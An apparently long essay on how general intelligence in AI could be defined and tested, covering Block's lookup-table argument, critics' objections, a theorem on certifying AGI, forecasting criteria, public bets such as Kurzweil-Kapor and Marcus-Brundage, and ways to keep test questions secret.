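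Some of their comparisons are also unfair to the machine. They say that a model given a transcript may mistake a threat such as "say that again and see what happens" for a neutral remark because it can't hear the speaker's voice, but neither can a person reading the same transcript.

### The look-up table

The best-known argument against a behavioral criterion is a 1981 thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* imagines a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply. A conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many ways. Before the test, a "very large and clever team" works through all of them and writes a sensible next line for each. When the judge types something, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and sends the line stored beside it.

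A hypothetical machine could discuss poetry or give advice about a divorce as well as its programmers could, just by searching a list. Philosophers now call this machine Blockhead (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). If Blockhead isn't intelligent, then intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin used this argument against Chen and colleagues in the comments at Daily Nous. He wrote that a big enough lookup table could do any task that a person can do through a keyboard, but nobody would call the table intelligent, only the people who wrote it.

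Maudlin also rejects step 3 of Chen and colleagues' argument. He accepts that people judge one another by behavior, but says they do so knowing that the other person is a human being who has a normal brain and isn't cheating with a phone. He compares this to recognizing fruit. A glance is enough in a grocery store, but not for someone who knows that many people have worked hard to make imitation fruit. Suppose one apple in 10,000 at the store is wax, half the apples in a theater's prop room are wax, and the wax ones look exactly like real ones. After a glance at an apple, an observer should be 99.99 percent confident that it is real in the store, but only 50 percent confident in the prop room.

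A fair observer can therefore reach different conclusions about a person and a machine that give the same answers. For example, passing the bar exam is weaker evidence of ability in a language model than in a person, because the model may have memorized similar questions. Chen and colleagues are right that the same rules of evidence should apply to both, but under those rules the observer should consider everything they know, including how the system was made. This knowledge can also help the machine's case. If a tester wrote the questions yesterday and showed them to nobody, memorization is a much less likely explanation.

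Knowing a system's origins can also suggest where it will fail. Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs Leiter Reports, says that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because the models learn from written opinions, which sometimes omit judges' political or economic reasons. A contributor replied that this sounds like ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. The reply is fair, since a brilliant student who had never met a judge might make the same mistake.

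Nobody could build Block's Blockhead. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words, which is less than a minute of speech. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's answer, quoted in course notes on Podchaser, is that his machine only has to be logically possible, because behaviorists generally presented their view as an analysis of the concept of intelligence. Maudlin likewise says that the machine's size is irrelevant. Both are right about definitions, since one conceivable counterexample refutes the claim that intelligence simply is a pattern of behavior.

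Behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence even if something unintelligent could in theory produce it. Footprints on a beach are good evidence that someone walked there, although the wind could conceivably carve the same shapes. An observer testing a real system for intelligence only has to consider alternatives that could exist. A complete table of open-ended conversations could not exist, so a long and varied enough test rules out a pure look-up table.

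Success on a test doesn't rule out a system that stores many examples and extends them with shallow rules. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that look-up tables are "unproductive", meaning that they can only give back what someone has put in. New problems can therefore help to show whether a system relies on a table. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, far too many to store, so a system that reliably multiplies random pairs must be calculating. But a pocket calculator can also multiply numbers it has never been given before, so the system might still have only a collection of narrow skills.

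*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* proposes a score to distinguish lookup tables from programs that follow rules. For a table, the score is the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, divided by the bits needed to store them. A table with 1,024 entries of 10 bits each scores 10/10,240, or about 0.001, and larger tables score even lower. A short program that gave the same 1,024 answers would score much higher. The score does separate tables from rules, but calculating it requires looking inside the system, and a compact multiplication program would score well without being generally intelligent.

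Maudlin goes further than Block. He says language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good output can be much smaller than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. We can see that Block's lookup table is unintelligent because we know exactly how it works, but nobody has a comparable description of a large language model.

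### What would convince people and what would make it true

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), Edward Feser, also a philosopher, accuses Chen and colleagues of avoiding the real question. He argues that the Turing test concerns what would lead people to judge a machine intelligent, while the dispute is about what would make it intelligent. He compares their definition to that of a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal. Pyrite would count as gold too, so the miner could not use the definition to prove he had found gold, even if he had. Feser takes intelligence to consist of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. In his view, skill in mathematics or science results from these capacities but isn't the same thing.

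The distinction is correct, and it resembles the one between a construct and a score, but it doesn't make tests irrelevant. The miner can measure his nugget's density by weighing it in water, and gold is nearly four times as dense as pyrite. Density isn't what makes something gold, but it would show which of the two he has. Psychologists similarly have tests of concept formation and reasoning, and several of the proposed batteries include them.

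Feser has another reason for dismissing test results, which is that he believes the way computers work already shows that they only imitate intelligence. He compares them to a stage magician, whose performance relies on sleight of hand and so isn't real magic, however good it gets. A computer, he argues, responds to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning, so a better program only produces a better imitation.

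This argument needs a reason to treat brains differently, since neurons also respond to physical signals. Feser defends his account of the human intellect in his book *Immortal Souls*, but readers who think the brain produces the mind will not accept that the argument applies only to machines. The comparison with magic is also weaker for some tasks, such as mathematical proof, because a machine that imitates a correct proof line by line has produced a correct proof, while a magician only seems to saw a woman in half.

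*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) also rejects Chen and colleagues' conclusion, but grants that a machine that behaves as if it can program is hard to tell from one that can, because code either runs or doesn't. Salvaggio thinks many other uses of language are different, because the words are supposed to convey something, such as the experience of police brutality.

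Readers of Feser's blog asked whether there is any task he predicts no computer will ever do. If there isn't, his view is compatible with every possible test result, even one showing that a machine can do every job and make great scientific discoveries. It would then be a view about the nature of minds and would not help anyone decide whether a system has the breadth of human ability.

### Which mechanism would satisfy a critic?

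Critics who think mechanism matters should be able to describe the evidence that would change their minds. Vannacci (2026) does so in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. Vannacci argues that the known mechanism of language models, predicting the next piece of text, already explains their behavior without any need for intelligence. In Vannacci's view, establishing AGI would require researchers to show that a system's behavior "cannot be fully accounted for by its known generative mechanism alone".

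No computer could meet this condition if its known mechanism includes its program, data and hardware, because together these account for everything it does. The condition would also make intelligence depend on how little we understand the system, so people would fail it too if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. Knowing that a system makes predictions also explains little of its behaviour, just as knowing that a chess player wants to win doesn't explain why she moved her bishop. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

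Engineers design language models to produce the signs that people associate with thought, so Salvaggio considers it circular to treat those signs as evidence of thought. This is a good reason to give little weight to fluent, humanlike conversation. A test avoids this problem to the extent that it measures something the developers didn't train the system to do.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can provide another kind of evidence. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a model that learned modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock, where nine hours after five o'clock is two o'clock. The model first memorized answers, then learned a general method of calculating them, and finally removed the memorized ones. Its answers to familiar sums would look the same before and after the change. Researchers can detect the difference by looking inside the model or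 by giving it a new sum.

Researchers can also test a theory about a mechanism by interfering with it. Suppose they think a model works out (2 + 3) × 4 by finding the sum, 5, and then multiplying. They look for a part of the network that represents the sum and replace its state with the state from another problem, where the sum was 11. If they are right, the answer should change from 20 to 44. A model that had only stored the answer to the original problem should not produce 44.

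A contributor to Leiter Reports recommends experiments of this kind over the familiar argument about whether models merely interpolate, or fill the gaps between their training examples. Inputs to these models vary in so many ways that almost any new one lies outside the range of the examples, so the word "interpolate" is hard to apply. The contributor also points to mixed results on whether models represent the world systematically. Chen and colleagues set an easier standard, under which a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A tester can check this by asking the system.

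Critics could state some of this evidence beforehand. Someone who thinks a model matches words instead of weighing evidence could predict that its confidence will stay the same when testers remove half of the evidence, and that no part of the network tracks how much evidence there is. Either prediction could turn out false. Marcus and his co-authors cite results of the first kind from medical research, where models stayed accurate when key information was missing. This suggests that the models were getting the answers some other way.

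It is much harder to specify a mechanism that would prove general intelligence. Maudlin wants a system to produce its behaviour in ways "appropriately similar" to ours, but he admits that nobody understands how we do it. Until someone does, critics can't say which similarities matter. Evidence about mechanism can show whether a system is using a particular shortcut, but it can't yet establish general intelligence without behavioural evidence.

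Some sceptics accept behavioural evidence. When a contributor to Leiter Reports asked what would convince people, another suggested that many would be much less hesitant if a machine reliably handled every detail of every non-manual job and social interaction. Marcus has his own list of tasks.

### Can a theorem rule out certification?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues mathematically that no general procedure can certify AGI. According to Majumdar, calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies a family of tasks, a probability distribution that weights each task, a way to score performance, and a budget for resources such as time and memory. An AGI must then satisfy nine conditions, including success on most tasks, learning that transfers between tasks, tolerance of small changes, and confidence that matches the system's actual success rate.

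A test for general intelligence needs a task distribution. The invented system K, for example, passed or failed partly according to how a panel weighted its tasks. Majumdar proves the general point, which also applies to people, since a surgeon would probably do badly on a test made up mostly of Finnish crosswords.

Majumdar also concludes that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can turn an AGI into a system that isn't one. The proof supports a weaker claim, because a small change matters only if the system is already close to the failure limit. Suppose the standard lets a system fail 5 percent of tasks. Moving 6 percent of the weight to a task that the system always fails will make it miss the standard. But if the system initially fails only 2 percent of tasks, moving 1 percent of the weight raises its failure rate to 3 percent at most, and it still passes. A separate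 proof about robustness has a similar flaw, because it counts any failure as a violation even though the rule allows a small share of failures.

The claim about certification relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result. Under this theorem, no program can correctly determine from the code of every other program whether it has a given behavioral property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no program can tell for every possible piece of code whether it will ever print the word "hello". Majumdar argues that being an AGI is a property of this kind, so no procedure can approve every AGI and reject everything else. An AI system checking whether its successors were AGIs would face the same limit.

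However, Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, whereas a test of AGI can use a finite set of tasks, each with a time limit. If the systems don't act at random, a certifier could run any of them on every task and count its successes. This might take far too long to be practical, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out.

Even where the theorem applies, it limits only procedures that must work for every program, so it doesn't prevent anyone from learning about a particular one. A programmer can see that a one-line program prints "hello" by reading it or running it. Someone evaluating GPT-6 Astra doesn't need a method that also works for every other program.

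Majumdar also proves that an observer who watches a system attempt a finite number of tasks can't reliably decide whether it is an AGI under every possible distribution of tasks. The proof depends on leaving the distribution open, since the observer may then never see the tasks that the system fails. If observers agree on a distribution first, they can use ordinary statistics. Suppose they draw 1,000 tasks at random from an agreed pool, and a system that has never seen them succeeds at 970. If its true success rate were 95 percent, it would have well under a 1 percent chance of succeeding at that many, so the observers can be confident that its rate is higher.

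Majumdar also gives a formula for systems that have practiced on the sampled tasks. If *n* practice tasks are drawn at random, the expected difference between such a system's average score on them and its average on the whole pool is at most √(2*I*/*n*), where *I* measures how much information the trained system carries about those particular tasks. If *I* is 5 and *n* is 1,000, the difference is at most 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If *I* is 500, the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing, so testing on fresh tasks is safer.

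Majumdar accepts that strong results are evidence of competence on a particular distribution of tasks, and rejects only the inference from that to generality on every distribution. People can therefore get good evidence about one system once they agree on the pool of tasks. Two observers could accept the same 970 successes and still disagree about whether the system is AGI, because one thinks the pool should have included more tasks that take weeks.

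## Naming the test in advance

People who wait for the score before judging a test can nearly always find a reason to accept or reject it. After a pass, they can decide that the tasks were too short or that long tasks never mattered much, depending on which result they wanted. Some people therefore want anyone who asserts or denies AGI to state beforehand which test and which score would change their mind, but few do. Brockman did not when he spoke about GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither did Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who also declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

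### A test that would compel assent

A dialogue posted online in 2022 contains a strict version of the demand to name a test in advance. One speaker says that PaLM, a Google language model of the time, is already an AGI, and the other, a professor, says it is as far from general intelligence as a rock is from a baby. The first speaker immediately drops the claim and asks the professor for a test instead. If a system failed the test, the professor should conclude that it was probably not an AGI, and if it passed, the professor would have to admit that it was.

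The professor answers that an AI able to replace more than half of all human jobs would definitely be an AGI. He reasons that an average person can learn an average number of jobs, so an AGI should be able to as well.

This answer meets only half of the demand, because passing the test would be convincing but failing it would be weak evidence against AGI. Like the wording of OpenAI's Charter, the test requires more than any one person can do, so a machine exactly as capable as one person would fail. The two speakers part without finding a better test.

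One reader of the dialogue disagreed, claiming to be able to do more than half of human jobs after about three weeks' training in each, if language were no barrier. Whether that is plausible depends on how one counts jobs. Suppose a country has 100 occupations, and the ten easiest to learn employ 55 percent of its workers. Someone who learned those ten could do more than half of all jobs if each worker counts as one job, but only a tenth if each occupation does. The professor would have to specify which count he meant.

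Stating a test is useful even when nobody else accepts it. The dialogue's author had met people who thought AGI would never exist and others who thought it already did, and suspected that some people in both groups expected exactly the same things to happen over the next few years. If those people each named a test, they would discover that they disagreed only about what to call "AGI". The author's draft list of definitions ends with "Impossible AGI", for people who would never accept any machine as general enough. Anyone who holds that view should say so at the start, because no test result could change it.

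### What a pass is worth

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new system is an AGI. She names a test that she expects 95 percent of AGIs and 10 percent of other systems to pass. Out of 1,000 systems like this one, she would expect 200 to be AGIs and 190 of those to pass. She would also expect 80 of the other 800 to pass. A pass should therefore raise her confidence to 190 out of 270, or about 70 percent.

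Suppose developers have studied the published test and trained their models on thousands of similar problems. AGIs pass as often as before, but 60 percent of other systems now pass as well. That makes 480 false positives and 190 true positives, so a pass raises her confidence only to about 28 percent.

She may not know whether the developer trained for the test. If she thinks both possibilities are equally likely, she should put the chance that an ordinary system passes at 35 percent, halfway between the two figures.

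| Chance that a system that is not an AGI passes | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 1.4% |
| 35% | 40% | 1.9% |
| 60% | 28% | 3.0% |

A score that would have been impressive when the observer named the test can therefore be weak evidence by the time a system reaches it. She can fairly discount the score if she has evidence of the training.

### When a test may be changed

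Before anyone runs the original test, the observer should put the chance of a pass at 27 percent. A pass would raise her confidence to 70 percent and a failure would lower it to 1.4 percent. Weighted by the chance of each result, these average to the 20 percent she started with. The weighted average equals the starting confidence for any test, because if she could predict that the result would lower her confidence on average, she should have lowered it already.

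Moving the goalposts breaks this rule. Consider a sceptic with the same starting point who will drop to 1.4 percent if the system fails but stay at 20 percent if it passes. The weighted average is about 6 percent rather than 20, so this sceptic's beliefs are inconsistent. An enthusiast can make the opposite mistake by going up to 70 percent after a pass but staying at 20 percent after a failure, which gives an average of about 34 percent.

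Revising a test is fair only if there is a reason to think that it passes more non-AGIs, or fails more AGIs, than people had supposed. The reason can come from what a system does after it passes, as it did with Deep Blue and chess. But it is circular to argue that a test must be bad because a system passed it and that system is obviously not an AGI. Criticism of a test should also apply to failures, so a sceptic who decides that a test measures only memory has to stop citing models' failures on it as evidence that they are not AGIs.

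Revising a test raises less suspicion when no system has passed it yet. One widely cited set of forecasting criteria for AGI has since been replaced. Its author called it out of date and posted a new version that he considered clearer and more thorough. No system had passed the old version, so nobody could accuse him of avoiding a result.

Observers have also changed their standards after seeing results, sometimes raising them and sometimes lowering them. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter on the AI effect, and suggests that most people in 1995 would have considered today's systems humanlike or better. By contrast, Marcus and his co-authors say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and complain that others have since weakened it to mean high benchmark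 scores or the ability to do paid work.

Some sceptics don't think moving the goalposts is a fault. In an online discussion of Marcus's criticisms, one commenter argued that calling a system generally intelligent isn't a prize for its developer, so fairness to the developer is irrelevant. Nobody can say exactly what human flexibility consists of, so people are entitled to answer "not yet" as long as they keep finding important abilities that machines lack. This is reasonable for any one missing ability. But Marcus is supposed to have identified whole classes of problems, such as physical and social reasoning, that will stay hard for language models. Another commenter replied that if such a class exists, someone should be able to build a benchmark on which models keep struggling year after year, a prediction that a sceptic could make in advance.

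### The Metaculus criteria

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, needed a definition of AGI that would allow a question to have a definite answer. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* sets four conditions, supposedly all easy for a typical college-educated person:

- The system reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Silver Prize in the Loebner contest.
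- It scores at least 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. In "the ladder didn't fit in the van because it was too long", "it" is the ladder, but if the last word is "short", "it" is the van.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
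- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

One system has to do all four. It must also be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it sees in the game, which excludes a bundle of four separate programs.

Current chatbots can easily explain themselves as the test requires, and they now have little trouble with sentences about ladders and vans. The mathematics is also easy for them, since GPT-5 earned full marks in that subject on the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues. But the third condition may still be unmet, because a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't check. Players have also written guides to all of the game's rooms, so a language model may know the way through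 before it starts. The 100-hour limit doesn't prevent this.

The first condition may be the hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is, because it is the only test in which someone actively tries to make the system fail. Jones and Bergen's five-minute chats with students and paid volunteers were an easier version. The Loebner contest no longer exists, so someone would have to decide what counts as a test of the same type.

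A second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has harder conditions. The copy on Manifold, a prediction market, describes them as achievable by at least some humans, whereas the earlier question referred to typical graduates. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions. It must also average 90 percent on a large set of questions, with at least 75 percent in every subject, and solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try.

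The car is probably the furthest off, because models controlling a humanoid robot were still bad at grasping dishes in November 2026. The minimum score for every subject could also be a problem. If 30 percent of the official answers in one subject are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score 70 percent in that subject and fail the whole test.

In February 2025 the forecasters' median date for this second question was April 2030. By March 2026 it was September 2032, according to a copy of the page kept by the Longterm Wiki. The date moved 29 months later in about 13 months, although models improved a great deal in that time. These forecasters commit only to a date. They don't promise to call the first system that meets the conditions an AGI, and some people already expect not to. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a small market on whether its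 creator will feel comfortable using the term for that system. In April 2026 traders put the chance that he won't at 76 percent.

### Two hours with expert judges

The author replaces those conditions with a single Turing test that is long, informed and adversarial. The AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. All the judges and human competitors have an expert understanding of current AI and the ways it fails. The judges try in good faith to expose the machine, and the human competitors try to prove that they are human. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 percent of the human competitors.

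That last rule is more lenient than it sounds. With five human competitors, 20 percent is one person, so the AI only has to avoid last place with half the judges. If the judges could not tell it from a person, each would place it last one time in six, and with five independent judges it would pass about 96 percent of the time. An AI that each judge places last 80 percent of the time would pass only about 6 percent of the time. The rule separates these two cases well and, unlike a rule that requires the machine to beat people, rarely fails a machine that is indistinguishable from them.

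GPT-4.5's success in 2025 would not count under these rules, and neither would a two-hour version of that test with the same students as judges, because the judges have to be experts.

### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a similar commitment much earlier. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) records Kapor's prediction that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins. The bet was the first on Long Bets, a project that, as Wired reported at the time, keeps the terms of bets public so that people can't remember only the predictions that came true.

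Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each spend two hours exchanging messages with each of four candidates, a computer and three people whom the judges don't know. That makes 24 hours of interviews. Everyone may invent a life history. The judges then say whether they think each candidate is human and rank the four from least to most human. The computer has to pass in two ways:

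1. At least two of the three judges must believe it is human.
2. Its median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.

This is harder to pass than the later Metaculus rule, because a computer that is impossible to tell from a person could easily fall in the lower half of the ranking by chance. The general rules also require at least three trials in each session but don't set how many the computer must pass. With three independent trials and an even chance of passing each, it would pass at least one 87.5 percent of the time and all three 12.5 percent of the time. A committee can set the number when it writes the detailed procedures, but to be fair it must do so before the trials begin.

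The bet has already affected what Kurzweil was willing to accept. In 2014 the organizers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil stood to gain from agreeing, but according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he published a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot, found it lacking, and predicted a long period of dubious claims. In a later interview transcribed by Coconote, he still predicted 2029 and still expected arguments, because the definition of the test "is not precise".

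Neither Kurzweil nor Kapor has won their bet yet. The conversations in Jones and Bergen's 2025 study were far too short to count. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil a 60 percent chance of winning.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks: four one might expect of ordinary adults, two for experts, and four at the limits of human ability.

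| | Task | Human level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a new film, follow its twists and characters, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adult |
| 2 | Read new novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult |
| 3 | Write brief biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious inventions | Ordinary adult |
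| 4 | Master the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert | Expert |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | The most proficient |
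| 8 | Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | The most proficient |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help | The most proficient |
| 10 | Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | The most proficient |

If AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks, Brundage wins and chooses a charity to receive $2,000 from Marcus. If they can do fewer, Marcus chooses one to receive $20,000 from Brundage. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91 percent sure of winning to break even. But each man has promised to give away his own sum either way, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. They also warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave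 Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning.

One system need not complete all the tasks, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify. A developer may spend around $1 million on computing and ten weeks of one person's time on each task. Several tasks come from *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus's open letter of May 2022, which followed Musk's prediction of AGI by 2029. The Next Web (2022) reported that Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet. The bet with Brundage leaves out the robotics tasks in Marcus's earlier proposals, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen.

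Marcus and Brundage agree in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. They rightly make no comparable claim about failure, because a system that did every task suited to ordinary adults and experts would be more capable than most people but would score only six, and Brundage would lose the bet. Readers complained about this, and one estimated that almost nobody could do the last few tasks. The bet is a reasonable test of whether AI has reached a very high level by a certain date, but as a criterion for AGI it would produce many false negatives.

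### The count so far

On September 2, 2026, Marcus (*Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*) wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". On a livestream a month earlier, Shapira (*Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE*, 2026) had gone through the predictions in Marcus's 2022 letter and treated them as refuted. Evidently, people can read the same list of tasks and still disagree about whether machines can do them.

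Marcus made his count a day before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and it now looks too low. There is a good case that task 4 has been met, since that model's successor mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. A strict judge might first want to see it play longer games.

For task 6, The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes a test in which models rebuild existing programs without seeing the code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, well within the bet's budget. The same work would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. However, the model was copying the behavior of a finished program, and a non-expert's description leaves much more to work out. In June 2026, every model tested still failed on the largest programs.

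Mathematics has seen the most progress. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This makes task 10 look feasible. But the clarified version requires success on each of 20 papers from different fields, and a system with a 95 percent chance of success on each paper would pass only 36 percent of the time.

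The judges would have to decide whether the same proof satisfies task 9. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and they would also have to decide how much of the work was Alpöge's. Other discoveries before the deadline may make the decision easier. Mowshowitz's *AI #191* reports that 58 percent of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, and Mowshowitz thought far more of them should have expected it.

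A lenient judge might therefore count four tasks as done already, and perhaps add the film and the novel. But *AI #196* also describes AI as "remarkably bad" at writing, and if no system produces a prize-worthy book or screenplay by the end of 2027, Brundage will need all eight of the other tasks. Marcus hasn't changed his mind. In September, his two main examples of what people can do and machines can't were not making things up and, for the best writers, producing work worthy of a Pulitzer.

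### A board game nobody has seen

A test that is much easier to run came up in a forum discussion about whether language models could turn into AGI. One participant expected any real AGI to improve itself explosively, and another asked what would prove him wrong. The first participant suggested inventing a board game about as complex as chess and explaining the rules in text and pictures. He predicted that a system that was not yet an AGI would play worse than an average person who was also new to the game. If a system played as well as the person and no explosive self-improvement followed, his view would be false.

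The comparison with people is fair because both sides start from the same rules, and a newly invented game can't be in the training data. Testers would also know how many games they need. If a model and a beginner are equally good and draws are impossible, the model will win 60 or more games out of 100 only about 3 percent of the time. The nearest published evidence is again ARC-AGI-3, in which players aren't told the rules but have no opponent.

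The participant immediately withdrew most of his commitment. He couldn't say how different the game would have to be from known ones, and he doubted that he would trust any test of this type. A system that invented a new scientific field on its own would convince him, but he admitted that this was far too much to require. He placed more hope in looking inside models for the mechanisms of general intelligence, and didn't expect any mixture of successes and failures to change his mind. Because he said this beforehand, he wouldn't be going back on his word if a model won at the new game next year and he remained unconvinced.

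### Keeping the questions secret

Naming a test in advance gives developers something to aim at. A reader of the Marcus-Brundage bet pointed out that profit-seeking companies race to beat tests of AI, but not to be the first to get a person through an exam. This is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being good once people have a reason to maximize it. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented ARC-AGI-3 in April 2026 as an early warning of AGI, but practice on similar games may explain some of the rise in scores since then.

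Observers can commit to a test by publishing the kind of task, the comparison group and the threshold, while keeping the tasks themselves secret. To prove later that they haven't swapped in harder or easier tasks, they can publish a digital fingerprint of the task file. This is a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered a single letter. In the test of rebuilding programs, the designers have kept 3 of the 25 programs private. But they chose programs whose source code was already public, so a model may have been trained on it. Initial checks suggested that memorization didn't explain most of the results.

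Tasks written after training ends are safer still. Testers could also give the system the old public tasks alongside the new ones. If it succeeds at 90 percent of the public tasks and 55 percent of equally difficult new ones, the difference suggests how much familiarity raised its score. A sealed set usually works only once, because the tasks pass through the developer's computers during the test.

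### Criteria chosen too early

Anyone who chooses a test years ahead has to guess what future systems will be like. Whoever wrote the first Metaculus question presumably imagined a machine that would have to discover the rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* by trial and error, not one that might have read about them. A sceptic who had promised to be convinced by success at the game would now have good reason to regret the promise.

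A partial solution is to attach probabilities to the test from the start. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra reviews ten predictions she made that January in areas such as video games, logistics and mathematics. In each of five areas, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one she gave about a 20 percent chance. If those figures were right, AI should manage about five of the ten. A result well above that would show that she had underestimated AI in general, whereas a single surprise might only mean she had misjudged one task. By March she had said publicly that another of her forecasts, about software, was too cautious.

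People can also agree in advance on how to change the rules. Kurzweil and Kapor may amend their rules only if these turn out to be inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out, or contrary to Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. Both men have to consent, or a committee decides if one is unavailable. Under a clause like this, whoever set the *Montezuma's Revenge* condition could replace the game with an unpublished one before any system had played it.

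### What counts as bug-free

A precise deadline is not much use if the task is vague. Readers of the Marcus-Brundage bet noticed that 10,000 lines of code could be a copy of a blogging site or the much harder core of an operating system, and that some programming languages need many more lines than others for the same job. Another reader asked about repeated attempts, since a system that invents cases in most of its legal briefs will sometimes produce a clean one. "Bug-free" is also a severe standard, because a programmer who averages one random mistake per 5,000 lines would write 10,000 lines without one only about 14 percent of the time.

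Marcus replied to one reader that the judges have broad discretion. If a film is deliberately ambiguous, he said, he would accept an answer that set out the considerations on each side. That is sensible, but it leaves more of the bet to the judges than the list of tasks suggests. Cotra had the same difficulty even when judging her own predictions. She first thought her forecast about AI getting a paper into a top mathematics journal had clearly failed, then found it more ambiguous. One of her harder tasks required a text adventure that she would consider as good as a particular well-regarded game. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, the two AI models she consulted agreed that this standard was pretty clearly not met, but only she could say for certain.

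Stated error rates leave the judges less to decide. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, describes a milestone in which a system misses fewer than 1 percent of blatant violations and gives reasonable justifications in more than 90 percent of ambiguous cases. Someone still has to decide which violations are blatant and which justifications are reasonable, but one good performance is no longer enough to pass. Marcus and Brundage could have set a similar threshold by requiring, for example, that a system write 50 briefs, at least 49 of them with no invented cases.

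It also helps to choose the judges early. On Metaculus, the person who wrote the first question rules on disputes with two AI experts he chooses. Kurzweil and Kapor each choose one member of their committee, and those two choose a third or leave the choice to the foundation behind Long Bets. If the first two always support their own side, the third decides everything. It is easier to agree on someone fair in 2002, when neither man knows which rulings he will want, than after a computer has nearly passed. OpenAI and Microsoft have agreed that an expert panel will verify any declaration of AGI. For the same reason, that panel would be more persuasive if its members stated their standard before they had a particular model to judge.

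### Abilities that arrive separately

Most of these tests assume that abilities would arrive more or less together, which seemed natural at the time. On that assumption, a machine that could do original mathematics would already be able to write a decent story, and success at any sufficiently hard task would be a sign of all the other abilities. But a model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis while AI writing was still poor, so a brilliant result in one area is now weaker evidence of ability in others.

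The rule for combining results matters more than the individual tasks. Metaculus requires a system to meet every condition, so the date depends on its weakest ability. Brundage's bet requires only eight tasks out of ten, and the system can fail any two. He could win with a system that can't follow a film or a novel, which most people would find very strange in a general intelligence.

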